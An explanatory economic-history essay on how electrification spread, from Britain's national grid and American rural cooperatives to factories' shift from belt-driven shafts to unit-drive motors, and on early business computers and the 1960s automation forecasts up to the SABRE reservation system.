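British law encouraged small suppliers. The Electric Lighting Act of 1882 gave local authorities the right to buy out a private company after 21 years, which was too short to attract much long-term investment. Parliament extended the period to 42 years in 1888. Many councils ran their own stations and did not want to give them up to a larger company. Shortly before the First World War, Greater London had 65 suppliers and 70 power stations using ten different frequencies, so a motor that worked in one district might not work in the next.

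Small, separate systems needed many spare generators. Suppose ten towns each have a peak demand of 10 megawatts and use 5-megawatt generators. Each town needs two generators to meet its peak and a third in case one fails, so the towns need 30 in all. If power lines connect the towns, 20 generators can meet the combined peak, and three or four spares may be enough. The towns may need even fewer generators if their peaks come at different times.

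Parliament created the Central Electricity Board in 1926 to build these connections. The Board selected the most efficient stations, told them when to run, bought their electricity and sold it back to the local suppliers, which it left in place with their existing customers. It also paid to bring most of the country to a single frequency. Its contractors built most of the national grid between 1929 and 1933, with about 4,000 miles of line. The technology was not new, since American companies had been using comparable voltages in the 1920s. The work took only about five years once one body had the authority and money to do it.

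British factories caught up with American ones quickly. By 1924, electric motors provided roughly half of the power in British factories, a level American factories had reached about five years earlier. Britain had the advantage of starting later. The grid cannot explain this early progress because the Central Electricity Board did not yet exist. The grid probably helped more in the 1930s, when electricity output rose to more than three times its 1926 level and the share of homes with electricity reached about two-thirds.

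### The cost of reaching a farm

A mile of line in an American city could serve 50 to 200 customers, while a mile in the countryside served about three, according to a 1925 trade publication that Lewis and Severnini quote. In one trial from that period, the power companies' trade association supervised the building of lines to 359 rural families and lost $8,000 on an investment of $94,000.

In another, more encouraging trial, eight farms at Red Wing, Minnesota, used 50 percent more electricity between 1923 and 1928 than the organisers had predicted. But the farmers had received their appliances and machinery free, so the trial showed how much power a fully equipped farm would use, not how many farmers could afford the equipment.

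President Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) in 1935 to lend money for rural lines. It charged about 3 percent interest over 25 years, when most comparable loans cost 6 percent. Its engineers doubled the distance between poles, removed bulky hardware and organised construction crews like an assembly line. Kitchens and Fishback report that these changes cut the cost of a line from $2,000 to $850 a mile.

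The table shows the effect on a farm's bill. It spreads the cost of a line over 25 years and assumes, for comparison, that a city line also cost $2,000 a mile.

| Type of line | Cost per mile | Interest rate | Yearly cost per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| City, 100 customers per mile | $2,000 | 6% | $1.60 |
| Rural, 3 customers per mile | $2,000 | 6% | $52 |
| Rural, cheaper design | $850 | 6% | $22 |
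| Rural, cheaper design and REA loan | $850 | 3% | $16 |

Cheaper construction accounts for $30 of the $36 saving and the lower interest rate for $6. But the comparison assumes that farmers' groups could have borrowed at 6 percent during the Depression, when many probably could not have borrowed at all.

The REA had expected to lend to existing power companies, but many of them thought its limits on prices would make rural lines unprofitable. About 90 percent of the money went to cooperatives, which were non-profit companies owned by their customers. A typical cooperative borrowed $230,000 to build 250 miles of line for 800 customers. Members paid $5 to join and could lose no more than that.

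Forming a cooperative was still difficult. Many farmers distrusted the idea because dairy cooperatives had failed in the 1920s, and power companies sent people to meetings to raise doubts. Some states had no suitable law, so the REA wrote a model one, which 23 states had passed by 1940. Organisers also had to get permission from every landowner along the route. Because wholesale electricity made up about three-quarters of a cooperative's payments, the REA rejected projects that could not buy it cheaply, which favoured places close to existing power lines.

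By 1940, loans from the Rural Electrification Administration had paid for over 250,000 miles of line and connected 956,000 farms, more than had gained electricity in the previous half-century. As many as 600 cooperatives had borrowed, according to *Meet Mr. Kilowatt* in Technology's Stories. More than 90 percent of farms had electricity by 1950.

At the end of 1942, fewer than 1 percent of borrowers were behind on repaying their loans. This suggests that a shortage of finance had held up some sound projects. It does not prove that the power companies had misjudged the market in the 1920s, because lines had since become much cheaper and cooperatives did not need to make a profit.

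### Farm output and land values

Kitchens and Fishback compared 1,377 mostly rural counties before and after the first REA loans. They related each county's change in farm output, land values and other measures to the amount the REA lent there per farm, allowing for other federal spending and distance from the existing grid. As a check, they tested whether counties that later received larger loans per farm had already been changing differently in the 1920s, and found no sign that they had.

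The average loan was $77 per farm in the county, in 1967 dollars. Kitchens and Fishback estimate that it raised the value of output by 5.4 percent per farm and 3.1 percent per acre, and the value of land and buildings by about 4.6 percent per acre. Farm output and land values declined during the 1930s even in the counties that received loans, so the loans made the declines smaller. Effects on manufacturing and retailing were generally small.

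The estimated increase in output per farm looks too large. The average loan, $77 per farm in 1967 dollars, was worth about $32 in the late 1930s. A typical project cost $288 per customer, so the loan would have connected at most one farm in nine. For output to rise by 5.4 percent across all farms, output on each newly connected farm would have had to rise by nearly half. Some of the estimated effect probably came from other advantages of the counties that organised successful cooperatives.

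Lewis and Severnini studied 2,162 rural counties with a different method. More than 600 large power plants opened between 1930 and 1960, and companies generally sited them to reduce costs and serve cities. A farming county that happened to be near a new plant was more likely to get electricity. The researchers therefore compared counties in the same state as plant openings changed the distance to the nearest large plant.

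Each ten-mile reduction in distance raised farm revenue by about 0.7 percent and the value of farmland and farm buildings by 0.45 percent. It also slowed the loss of farm jobs, but had no clear effect on total population or wages. Lewis and Severnini use these results and the change in the share of farms with electricity to estimate that electricity was worth about $2,400 a year to a farm in 1990 dollars, or 24 percent of its income. A mile of REA line cost less than $7,200, also in 1990 dollars, so with three farms to the mile the benefits would have covered the cost in about a year.

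That estimate is fragile. A ten-mile reduction in distance raised the share of farms with electricity by only about a third of a percentage point. Taken literally, the figures imply that getting electricity more than doubled the value of a farm's land. New power plants may have helped nearby counties in other ways, although the effect on land values remained when the analysis excluded counties within 30 miles of a plant. Chance variation in the land-value result alone puts the estimate anywhere from roughly $400 to $4,400 a year. Both studies support the view that electricity made farms more productive and valuable, but neither measures the gain precisely.

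The largest local effects of early access to electricity appeared decades later. Lewis and Severnini compared counties that gained most of their access to power in the 1930s with similar counties that gained it between 1940 and 1960. In 1960, when nearly every farm had electricity, the early counties had about 3 percent more people, a gap small enough to be due to chance. By 2000, they had about 15 percent more. Near cities, much of the growth was probably suburban, and farmland shrank, while farther away farming expanded.

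### Household life and the wait for appliances

Lewis and Severnini attribute about 60 percent of the benefit of rural electricity to better homes and the rest to more productive farms. Electric light replaced smoky kerosene lamps. A washing machine saved about nine hours of work a week. An electric pump saved families the walk to fetch water, which the REA estimated at 350 miles a year for a family of five.

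These savings did not give women much more free time. Lewis and Severnini cite research showing that total hours of housework in the United States barely changed between 1920 and 1960. Families seem to have used the time saved for other work at home, including child care. Kitchens and Fishback found that the average REA loan reduced infant mortality by about 4 percent, or roughly an eighth of the fall in the counties that received loans.

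Households connected to the grid gained these benefits gradually, because they also had to pay for wiring and appliances. Farm families usually started with lights, an iron and a radio, since pumps and refrigerators cost far more. According to the 1940 census, nearly four-fifths of all American homes had electric light, but only 44 percent had a mechanical refrigerator.

The federal government tried to help households use electricity sooner by expanding credit. The Electric Home and Farm Authority, created in 1934, financed appliances, and the Federal Housing Administration insured loans for rewiring and home improvements. Lewis and Severnini think this credit allowed nearly all American households to take full advantage of electricity, but they did not test its effect separately.

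The wait can last much longer. Masselus et al. (2024) followed 41 communities in rural Rwanda for up to ten years after the grid arrived. Almost half the households still had no connection, and appliance use was low and had not grown. Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2020), in *Does Household Electrification Supercharge Economic Development?*, conclude that connecting homes brings little economic gain unless people also get other help to use the power. Poverty alone may not explain why American farms did better. Kitchens and Fishback describe incomes and roads in many of the areas the REA served as similar to those in developing countries today.

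## How American factories changed from shafts to electric motors

When American factories got electricity, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor that turned the same shafts, and changed nothing else. Electric motors came to drive most American factory machinery between 1899 and 1929, but productivity grew quickly only in the last decade of that period. Economic historians long attributed the delay to old buildings and machinery and to the work of redesigning factories around the motor. Recent studies of particular places and mills attribute more of it to the price of electricity.

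### The belt-driven factory

Nobody collected full statistics on how factories carried power to their machines, so Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) reconstructs the history from trade journals and the proceedings of engineering societies.

Until the late nineteenth century, most factories ran on a single steam engine or water wheel, which turned line shafts, iron or steel rods about three inches thick. The shafts hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts linked them to shorter countershafts, and more belts ran down from these to the machines. To start a machine, a worker pulled a lever that shifted its belt onto a driving pulley.

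The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. A large plant had thousands of feet of shafting and belts and thousands of small oilers, which machine operators filled every day. Belts stretched, so workers had to shorten them and re-lace the ends. Machines stood in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. A broken shaft stopped work in a whole room, and fire could spread through the holes where belts passed between floors.

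Turning the shafts took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. Estimates varied because friction stayed about the same however many machines were running. In 1891 H. C. Spaulding, a mechanical engineer, complained that most large plants used power to turn their shafts "when not a single machine tool is in operation".

### One motor in place of the engine

Manufacturers probably first used electric motors in 1883, but most early motors had less than one horsepower. Frank Sprague, a former employee of Edison, introduced larger and more reliable ones in 1885. Printers and clothing makers were among the first buyers, because they needed clean rooms and steady speeds. A 10-horsepower motor at a Boston printing works took up less than 18 cubic feet, while a steam engine for the same work would have needed at least ten times the space.

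Motors were also cheaper than steam engines for small shops. In 1891 a small steam engine burned 7 to 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, while a large one burned as little as 1.5. The engineer Louis Bell said in a lecture that year that a shop could buy five horsepower of electricity for the daily wage of the man who would have tended its engine. Large factories, however, already had efficient engines, and the new power companies could rarely supply them with enough cheap electricity.

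Some large mills near water power did switch to electric motors. The Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, bought motors that ran on electricity from a dam upriver and put them in the basement next to the engines they replaced. One motor drove 1,200 looms. This arrangement, called electric line shaft drive, saved coal or an engine-tender's wages. It was also cheap to adopt because the shafts, belts, oil and rows of machines stayed as they were. A shoe factory in Maine still used it in 1962.

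### A motor for each group of machines

Spaulding proposed replacing the long shaft with several short ones, each with its own motor and group of machines. The General Electric plant in Schenectady, New York, was probably the first to do this on a large scale. By 1892 it had 43 motors turning 5,260 feet of shafting, about 120 feet per motor.

With group drive, a foreman could stop one department's shafts without stopping the others. This mattered because even the busiest tools stood idle for a quarter of working hours, according to an estimate by Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University. The Morris Safe Company in Massachusetts estimated that its new plant used 20 to 25 percent less coal than its old one. But the short shafts still wasted a lot of power. In a test described in 1895, seven lathes and a grindstone shared a 3-horsepower motor, and turning their shafts took 56 to 88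 percent of the power used.

Saving energy did little for profits, because fuel or purchased electricity usually made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of a product's cost. Using a quarter less energy therefore cut total costs by at most 0.75 percent.

Owners gained more from the freedom to design a different building. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Connecticut with six wings at right angles to the main block, which would have been very awkward to reach with belts. Owners could put related machines together in one department, and a breakdown stopped only that department. Many also paid less for fire insurance, because the walls and floors no longer needed holes. But each group of machines still had a shaft, belts and dripping oil, and the machines had to stand where the belts could reach them.

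### A motor for each machine

Unit drive did away with the shafts altogether. Staff at the United States Government Printing Office, one of the first large users, found that with 13 presses running, unit drive used 12 percent less electricity per printed impression than group drive. With only five running, it used about 42 percent less, because no shafts were turning for the idle presses.

Devine estimated how much of the energy in coal reached the machines at full load in the years 1900 to 1920.

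| How the factory drove its machines | Shafts still turning | Share of the coal's energy reaching the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine and belts | All | 3–8% |
| Group drive, own power plant | Short ones | 3–6% |
| Unit drive, own power plant | None | 5–8% |
| Group drive, purchased electricity | Short ones | 5–9% |
| Unit drive, purchased electricity | None | 10–12% |

At full load, a factory that generated its own electricity for group drive did no better than one with a steam engine and belts. Its savings came from switching off idle departments. Unit drive with power from a large, efficient station was clearly the best combination, but few factories could buy that power in 1900.

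Unit drive also needed far more motors. A motor for a group could be sized for the group's average demand, but a motor for one machine had to meet that machine's highest demand. Total motor capacity was therefore often five to seven times that of group drive, and the equipment usually cost somewhat more. Lower spending on energy, oil and belt repairs often offset the extra cost.

The larger gains came from changes owners could make once the shafts were gone. They could arrange machines in the order of the work and move one without stopping the rest. Cranes could travel overhead where belts had been. Rooms were brighter and cleaner, and machines no longer slowed down when a belt slipped. A growing firm could add a building without rehanging its shafting. The Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into its existing building, and the office's chief electrician said the pressroom's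 output rose by 15 percent.

In 1901 Crocker reported that when factories switched to electric motors, output often rose by 20 to 30 percent with the same floor space, machines and workers. That is probably too high for a typical factory, because he was summarising the experience of manufacturers who had chosen to switch, and he had co-founded a company that made motors.

### What engineers expected

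Some engineers saw the possibilities of electric drive early. Spaulding said in 1891 that a printing house could already be equipped "without using a hanger, line shaft, or belt". At an engineers' meeting in 1895, Oberlin Smith argued that it hardly mattered whether motors used 5 or 20 percent more power, given their other advantages. Samuel Vauclain, superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, said in 1901 that he would have installed electric drives "even if they required several times the power" of shafts and belts.

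Charles Emery told the 1895 meeting that putting a motor on every tool was an "extreme view", because driving machines in groups required fewer motors and less total capacity. Most engineers in the 1890s agreed with him about all but the largest machines. By 1904 opinion had shifted, and the engineer G. S. Dunn was confident that unit drive would "soon be adopted for even very small machines".

In 1926 F. H. Penney, an engineer at General Electric, still thought it hard to choose between group and unit drive without knowing the details of a factory, although he believed that unit drive was by then more common in new installations. The leading engineers had therefore known about the main benefits of unit drive for about two decades before most factories gained them. Owners who did not attend the engineers' meetings may have known much less.

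The equipment was also immature when Dunn made his forecast. In 1901 toolmakers still designed most of their machines for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their range for unit drive. Another engineer, F. B. Duncan, said that year that machine tools needed a complete redesign. Alternating-current motors were cheap and simple, but their speed was hard to vary. This became less of a problem as factories bought more specialised machines that each ran within a narrow range of speeds. Even in 1928, a textbook described building the motor into the machine as only a trend.

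### The spread of motors and the survival of steam

Devine's figures, in thousands of horsepower, show how motors spread. They leave out engines that powered a factory's own generators, to avoid counting the same power twice.

| Year | Steam driving machines directly | Water driving machines directly | Electric motors | Motors' share of all capacity | Share of motor capacity using purchased electricity |
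|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 4,581 | 1,242 | 16 | 0.3% | – |
| 1899 | 8,022 | 1,236 | 475 | 5% | 37% |
| 1909 | 12,116 | 1,273 | 4,582 | 25% | 36% |
| 1919 | 11,956 | 970 | 15,612 | 53% | 57% |
| 1929 | 7,969 | 623 | 33,844 | 78% | 64% |

Motors did less of the work than their share of capacity suggests, especially by 1929. When a factory moved from group to unit drive, its motor capacity could rise fivefold even though its machines did the same work.

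In a 1990 article, the economic historian Paul David attributed the slow start to sunk capital in factories built for steam or water. The figures for steam fit his explanation. Between 1909 and 1919, motor capacity more than tripled, but the steam capacity driving machines directly fell by only 1 percent. Manufacturers were mostly adding motors to their existing steam equipment. In the 1920s they got rid of a third of that steam capacity.

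The fall in electricity prices after 1914–17 would also have led owners to scrap their engines, and national totals cannot separate the two causes. But Devine reports that power companies won over firms building new factories more easily than those already generating their own electricity, as David's explanation would predict.

Large firms could use electric motors without a power company by generating their own electricity. In 1909 nearly two-thirds of motor capacity ran on electricity that factories generated themselves, mostly with steam. Small firms often could not afford their own power plants and rented space in buildings where the landlord supplied power from a shaft. They got their first real chance to use motors when a power company arrived. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend out motors, with free engineering and installation.

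### The surge of the 1920s

Total factor productivity (TFP) in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about thirty years before 1919, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. David and Wright estimate that it rose 76 percent over that decade, compared with 22 percent for the whole private economy.

According to figures Devine uses, manufacturing output rose by 64 percent between 1919 and 1929, while hours of work fell by 5 percent and capital grew by only 8 percent. Capital needed per unit of output therefore fell by about a third, after rising for forty years.

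David and Wright found that productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 industry groups. The exception, transport equipment, had already grown exceptionally fast in the previous decade. Capital per unit of output fell in 15 of 17 groups, although it had risen in all 17 between 1899 and 1909. Such widespread changes probably had a cause that affected almost every industry at once, rather than rapid growth in a few.

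Electric motors saved capital by removing heavy shafts and allowing lighter, single-storey buildings. Materials also moved through the factory faster, so the same machines produced more. David and Wright found that output per unit of capital rose more in industries that electrified more, and that this link grew stronger during the 1920s.

Labour also became more expensive in every industry. More than a million immigrants a year had arrived in the decade before 1914. The First World War stopped most immigration, and new laws in the early 1920s kept it low. After 1920, an hour of factory work cost 50 to 70 percent more, relative to other prices, than ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about hiring, and workers changed jobs less often.

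High wages gave owners a reason to scrap old plant, buy machines that moved materials, and organise work more carefully, whatever powered their factories. Because wages rose while unit drive was spreading, the timing of the productivity surge cannot show how much of it came from motors. High wages and unit drive also reinforced each other. A motor on every machine made it easier to rearrange jobs, and a fast, closely linked production line needed reliable workers. In *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003), David and Wright add that the effect of a new technology typically depends on coincidences of this kind.

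Management was changing as well. Devine cites the historian Alfred Chandler, who attributed much of the improvement after the First World War to large companies run by salaried managers. In the early 1920s Henry Ford cut the time it took to turn iron ore in the mine into a finished car from 14 days to 3.4. He did this partly by buying mines, ships and a railway, so the motors in his factories can explain only part of the time saved.

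British factories were also electrifying, and wages had jumped there too. Between 1924 and 1937, capital per unit of output fell in every British manufacturing group, but manufacturing TFP grew by only 1.9 percent a year, up from 0.6 percent before 1914. Electric motors and high wages were evidently not enough to produce a surge as large as the American one. David and Wright suggest that American high schools supplied workers who could learn new routines quickly, and that American managers had more practice in coping with high wages. Britain's export industries were also in trouble in the 1920s, which makes the comparison less clear.

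### Factories near hydropower

Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020, revised 2024) found in *Powering Up Productivity* that factories with cheap electricity did not wait long to benefit from it. If old plant and reorganisation had caused the delay, these factories should have waited a long time too.

The researchers used census figures from 1890 to 1940 for 142 industries in 134 urban areas. They measured how much power each industry needed in 1890, before motors had spread, and whether each area lay within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant. Early power lines did not carry electricity far, and hydropower was usually much cheaper than electricity from coal.

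The method compares the gap in growth between industries near hydropower with the same gap far from it. Suppose that near hydropower, output per worker grows by 40 percent in flour milling, which needs a lot of power, and by 20 percent in clothing, which needs little. Far from hydropower, it grows by 25 percent in milling and 15 percent in clothing. Milling's lead is 20 percentage points near hydropower and 10 elsewhere, so the estimated effect of cheap electricity is the difference, 10 points. This comparison cancels out progress that milling made everywhere and advantages that help every industry in a city, such as a good harbour.

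Fiszbein and colleagues compared an industry at the 75th percentile of power needs with one at the 25th. By 1900, being near hydropower had raised output per worker in the first industry by about 4 percent relative to the second. The difference grew to 10 to 11 percent by 1920 and stayed near that level until 1940. There was no difference in 1880, before the hydropower plants existed.

Fiszbein and colleagues then compared industries nationally, ignoring location as earlier researchers had done, and found no clear gain in power-intensive industries until 1930. The national averages combined factories that had cheap electricity and gained early with a larger number that had to wait for it. They conclude that the main barrier was expensive or unavailable electricity, and that reorganisation mattered less than historians had thought.

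Factories near hydropower reorganised quickly. Within about ten years of electricity's arrival, industries there that used a lot of power had more capital per worker, a smaller share of skilled craftsmen, a larger share of less skilled production workers and a wider range of jobs.

The date of 1900 is less certain than the result for 1920. The main measure of hydropower uses a 1912 map of plants, some of which opened after 1900. When the researchers used only places that already had a large plant in 1900, the estimates were much less precise but still showed gains by 1920.

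The size of the effect is also doubtful. The estimates for 1920 imply that using 1 percent more electric horsepower per dollar of value added raised output per worker by 1.5 percent. At that rate, doubling the electric horsepower per dollar of value added would almost triple output per worker, which is hard to believe. Other advantages of cheap power, or of these locations, probably contributed to the estimated gain.

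Output per worker here means the value each worker added, in money, so higher profit margins would also raise it. The early gains were concentrated where firms were already large, and the researchers suspect that these firms kept prices up when their costs fell. Where firms were small, output and jobs grew substantially, but output per worker showed no clear gain until 1940. Some of the rapid productivity gain may therefore have been extra profit.

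### Cotton mills in North Carolina

National records for individual factories from this period no longer exist, but the state of North Carolina published its own. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, used the state's records to follow 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926, as the share of mills using electricity rose from 5 to 83 percent.

Damron compared each mill with itself before and after it adopted electricity, allowing for changes that affected all mills in a given year. Output per worker rose by about 10 percent and total factor productivity by 9 percent. The mills used more horsepower and more spindles per worker, but these explain little of the gain. They were no more likely than before to run night shifts or make more valuable products. Damron infers that they had rearranged their machines, though the records do not describe the layout of any mill. A new manager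 or better machinery that arrived with the motors could have had the same effect.

Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11 percent more per worker than mills without electricity. Mills that combined electricity with steam or water power produced only about 1 percent more, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This supports the view that adding a motor to an old system achieved little. But these were different mills, and the all-electric ones may also have had newer buildings and machines.

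Gains may have been larger in other industries. Damron could trace 1,140 other factories from 1915 to 1920, and those that adopted electricity increased their output per worker by about 25 percent. Allowing only for chance variation, the increase could be anywhere from about 6 to 46 percent.

The records are also consistent with sunk capital slowing the adoption of electricity. After 1915 new mills overwhelmingly chose electricity, while many old ones kept their existing power source. Mills with steam engines switched sooner than those with water wheels, which cost little to run. By 1929 purchased electricity supplied 77 percent of the power in North Carolina's cotton mills, but only 41 percent in Massachusetts, where the industry was much older.

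Access to electricity also mattered. Factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity, but those between 30 and 70 kilometres away were no more likely to than factories farther away. Of the 19 mills that opened after 1919 without electricity, five were in towns where no other mill had it.

The evidence on finance is weaker. In 1915 factories owned by corporations were 26 percentage points more likely to use electricity than those with a single owner. The difference shrinks to 9 points within the same industry, and to 3 points among factories with similar amounts of capital. Damron thinks small firms had trouble raising money. They may also have had less use for motors.

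### Cheap power or reorganisation

A lack of cheap electricity explains much of the slow adoption before about 1917, particularly among small firms and in places far from hydropower. But the arrival of cheap power cannot explain the size of the surge that followed, because energy made up at most about 3 percent of a typical product's cost, and even free electricity would have saved manufacturers very little directly.

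Switching to motors was also not enough to produce the 76 percent rise in American manufacturing TFP in the 1920s. Motors' share of capacity rose by 25 percentage points that decade. If every factory that switched gained 9 percent in TFP, as the North Carolina mills did, the switch would have raised manufacturing TFP by only about 2 percent. Cotton mills may have had less to gain than most factories, because their long rows of similar machines suited a shaft, but a gain three times as large would still have raised manufacturing TFP by only about 7 percent.

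Damron cites studies that credit electrification with a quarter to a half of the decade's TFP growth, which would mean it raised TFP by roughly 15 to 33 percent. If so, factories that already had motors in 1919 must also have improved a great deal, by moving from group to unit drive, rearranging their machines or putting up new buildings. Reorganisation therefore probably accounts for most of electricity's contribution to the surge, with the rest of the surge coming from higher wages, better management and other inventions.

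Reorganisation is a less convincing explanation for the long wait. About forty years passed between the first factory motors and the surge, but in factories near hydropower the mix of jobs and machines changed within about ten years of electricity's arrival. Those factories may have been the easiest to change, so others could have taken longer. Even if they took twenty years, half of the wait would still be due to expensive electricity, unsuitable machine tools and old plant that was still worth running.

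## Early computers and the automation that was forecast for the 1960s

American factory owners took decades to get rid of their shafts and steam engines. Offices had less invested in old machinery when computers went on sale in the early 1950s, and most users rented a computer by the month, so they needed little capital to start. Computers spread quickly, but the automatic factories and offices that some experts forecast for the 1960s and 1970s did not arrive on time. Programs proved harder to write than computers were to build, and some forecasters assumed abilities that no machine yet had.

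### Machines that could do any job

John Diebold, a management consultant, helped to popularise the word "automation" with a 1952 book subtitled *The Advent of the Automatic Factory*. He came to describe automation as a way of thinking as much as a way of doing, because engineers could now plan a whole factory or office as one system instead of improving it machine by machine. Owners would therefore have to redesign their products and procedures as well as buy equipment.

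In 1957 Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, said that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. In 1960 he wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts back to their original texts, points out that this sentence is less extreme in context. Simon was describing what machines would be able to do, and he expected people to keep many jobs for economic reasons.

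Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, quotes Simon's example, in which computers are a thousand times as fast as bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times as fast as stenographers at taking dictation. If a computer costs $300 an hour and a clerk $2 (invented prices), the computer does a bookkeeper's hour of work for 30 cents and a stenographer's for $3. A company would replace its bookkeepers and keep its stenographers, although the computer is faster at both jobs.

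Simon also expected machines to match the brain's problem-solving within about a decade, while eyes, hands and legs would take much longer to replace.

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of academics, writers and activists that included the chemist Linus Pauling, sent President Johnson a more alarming memorandum. Its members believed that computers and self-regulating machines were creating "almost unlimited productive capacity" that needed less and less human labour. They noted that output per hour had grown by more than 3.5 percent a year from 1961 to 1963, that unemployment was stuck at about 5.5 percent, and that private industry had almost stopped creating jobs outside services. They declined to predict exactly how fast the change would come, but insisted that it was not three or four generations away. They wanted the government to guarantee every family an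 adequate income as a right.

They wrote that a machine might cost as little as a third of the yearly wages of the worker it replaced, which raises doubts about their other figures. At that price, the machine would pay for itself in four months, and employers would have bought it as fast as manufacturers could supply it. Either machines this cheap were rare, or the price left out much of what a buyer had to spend.

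### What a computer cost

In 1954 General Electric received a UNIVAC computer in Louisville for business use. Until then, according to *The Computers of Tomorrow* (Greenberger, 1964), people had used computers almost entirely for scientific calculation. The United States had roughly 250 computers in 1955 and 5,000 in 1960, though estimates vary with what counts as a computer. Greenberger put the number at more than 20,000 in 1964, and by 1970 it had passed 50,000.

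The prices below are approximate and depended on the equipment a customer chose.

| Computer | First delivered | Main memory | Price at the time | In 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNIVAC I | 1951 | 12,000 characters | $1.25–1.5 million | $16–19 million |
| IBM 650 | 1954 | 20,000 digits | $3,750 a month | $46,000 a month |
| IBM 7090 | 1959 | 197,000 characters | $2.9 million, or $63,500 a month | $33 million, or $720,000 a month |
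| IBM 1401 | 1960 | 1,400–16,000 characters | from $2,500 a month | from $28,000 a month |
| PDP-8 | 1965 | 8,000 characters | $18,000 | $190,000 |

The largest memory in the table could hold about a third of a long novel. The UNIVAC had some 5,000 vacuum tubes and drew about 125 kilowatts, nearly all of which turned into heat, so its owner needed a large room and a powerful cooling system. Transistors made later machines smaller and more reliable, but every installation still needed operators, programmers and clerks to punch data onto cards, and employing them often cost as much as the computer.

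Suppose an office rents a small computer for $2,500 a month and spends another $2,500 a month on staff for it. If a clerk costs $350 a month, the computer has to do the work of more than 14 clerks to save any money. An insurance company could easily find that much routine work, but most small firms could not.

Large banks waited to automate until the late 1950s, when manufacturers offered equipment designed to handle cheques. They then automated most of their main accounting in about five years, which suggests that a lack of suitable equipment had held them back more than reluctance to change.

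### The sceptics and the National Commission

Time's *The Brain Builders* (1955) called unemployment from automation a "perennial fallacy". The number of office workers had risen from 5.1 million to 8.1 million in ten years, although offices had bought many new machines. Few offices had computers yet, so the figures showed only that earlier machines had not reduced office work. Economist Writing Every Day's *Automation report from 1958* (2022) describes a 1958 government study of computers and clerical jobs, which included a special report on programmers and correctly predicted that data processing would create many new jobs.

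The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider doubted that machines would soon work alone. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) he observed that engineers had often tried to build fully automatic systems and ended up with semi-automatic ones, in which people did whatever the engineers could not feasibly automate. He proposed designing computers to work with people instead. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much military thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider concluded that people and computers might work closely together for 15 years before then, but added that it could be 10 years or 500.

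Simon did not fear mass poverty. According to Digitopoly's *an old result on automation and wages* (2019), his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation* contained a proof that new technology would not lower the wages of all workers, and that average wages should rise if capital became cheaper relative to consumer goods. He expected the average family to earn $28,000 a year, in 1966 dollars, soon after 2000. The economist Robert Heilbroner, who had signed the Triple Revolution memorandum, ridiculed this figure in a review. Technology Job Is No Excuse's *Automation Anxiety* (2013) quotes the review. At the same rate of growth, families would earn $224,000 by the mid-2060s, and Heilbroner thought they would stop wanting more goods long before that. American families earned about $66,000 on average in 2000, at most half of Simon's forecast after allowing for inflation.

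Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress to examine the question. Its members included Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM, the union leader Walter Reuther and Robert Solow, who later made the remark about computers and productivity statistics. In its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the commission rejected the idea that machines were about to make paid work obsolete. Output per hour in the private economy had grown by 3.2 percent a year since 1947, compared with 2 percent in the previous 35 years. Outside farming, the growth rate had risen less, from 2 to 2.5 percent. The commission concluded that technical change had sped up without a "sharp break", and that a break was unlikely in the next decade.

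It also explained unemployment differently. Unemployment falls only when

growth of output > growth of the labour force + growth of output per hour − yearly fall in hours per worker

In the late 1950s output grew too slowly to meet this condition. The Commission calculated that an extra 0.4 percentage points of growth a year would have kept unemployment from rising between 1953 and 1960. After 1960 growth picked up, helped by tax cuts, and unemployment fell from 5.6 to 4.1 percent by the end of 1965 while the number of computers more than quadrupled, which is strong evidence against the memorandum's explanation. The Commission was still concerned about displaced workers, and it too recommended a minimum income for families, along with public jobs for people who could find no other work.

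The Commission had asked researchers how long inventions took to spread. Frank Lynn studied 20 major innovations and found that the time from discovery to commercial product had fallen from 37 years in the early twentieth century to 14 years after 1945. Edwin Mansfield studied 12 innovations in four industries and found a similar lag before first use. It then took 1 to 15 years for half the firms in an industry to adopt the innovation, and there was only slight evidence that the spread was getting faster. Both samples were small, but the findings were a much better guide to the 1970s than the memorandum was.

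### SABRE, from a conversation to routine use

In 1953 an IBM salesman, Blair Smith, sat next to the president of American Airlines, C. R. Smith, on a cross-country flight. The airline's clerks kept bookings on handwritten cards in a rotating file, and a reservation took an average of 90 minutes to process, according to IBM's *Sabre*. Flights often left with empty seats or too many passengers. Blair Smith suggested that a computer could track each passenger's name and itinerary as well as the number of seats left.

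IBM had a model in SAGE, an air defence system for which it was building computers. SAGE collected radar reports over telephone lines and processed them immediately. The American government had already paid for much of the hardest research through SAGE. Even so, IBM and the airline talked for several years before IBM made a formal proposal on 18 September 1957 (Aviation Trivia, 2015). They signed a development contract in 1959, and the system, called SABRE, was fully working in 1964.

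| SABRE in the mid-1960s | |
|---|---|
| Computers | two IBM 7090s, at Briarcliff Manor, New York |
| Terminals | 1,500 |
| Telephone lines | more than 10,400 miles |
| Total cost | about $40 million ($430 million in 2026 dollars) |
| Hardware | about $30 million |
| Development work | 400 person-years |
| Reservations | 7,500 an hour |

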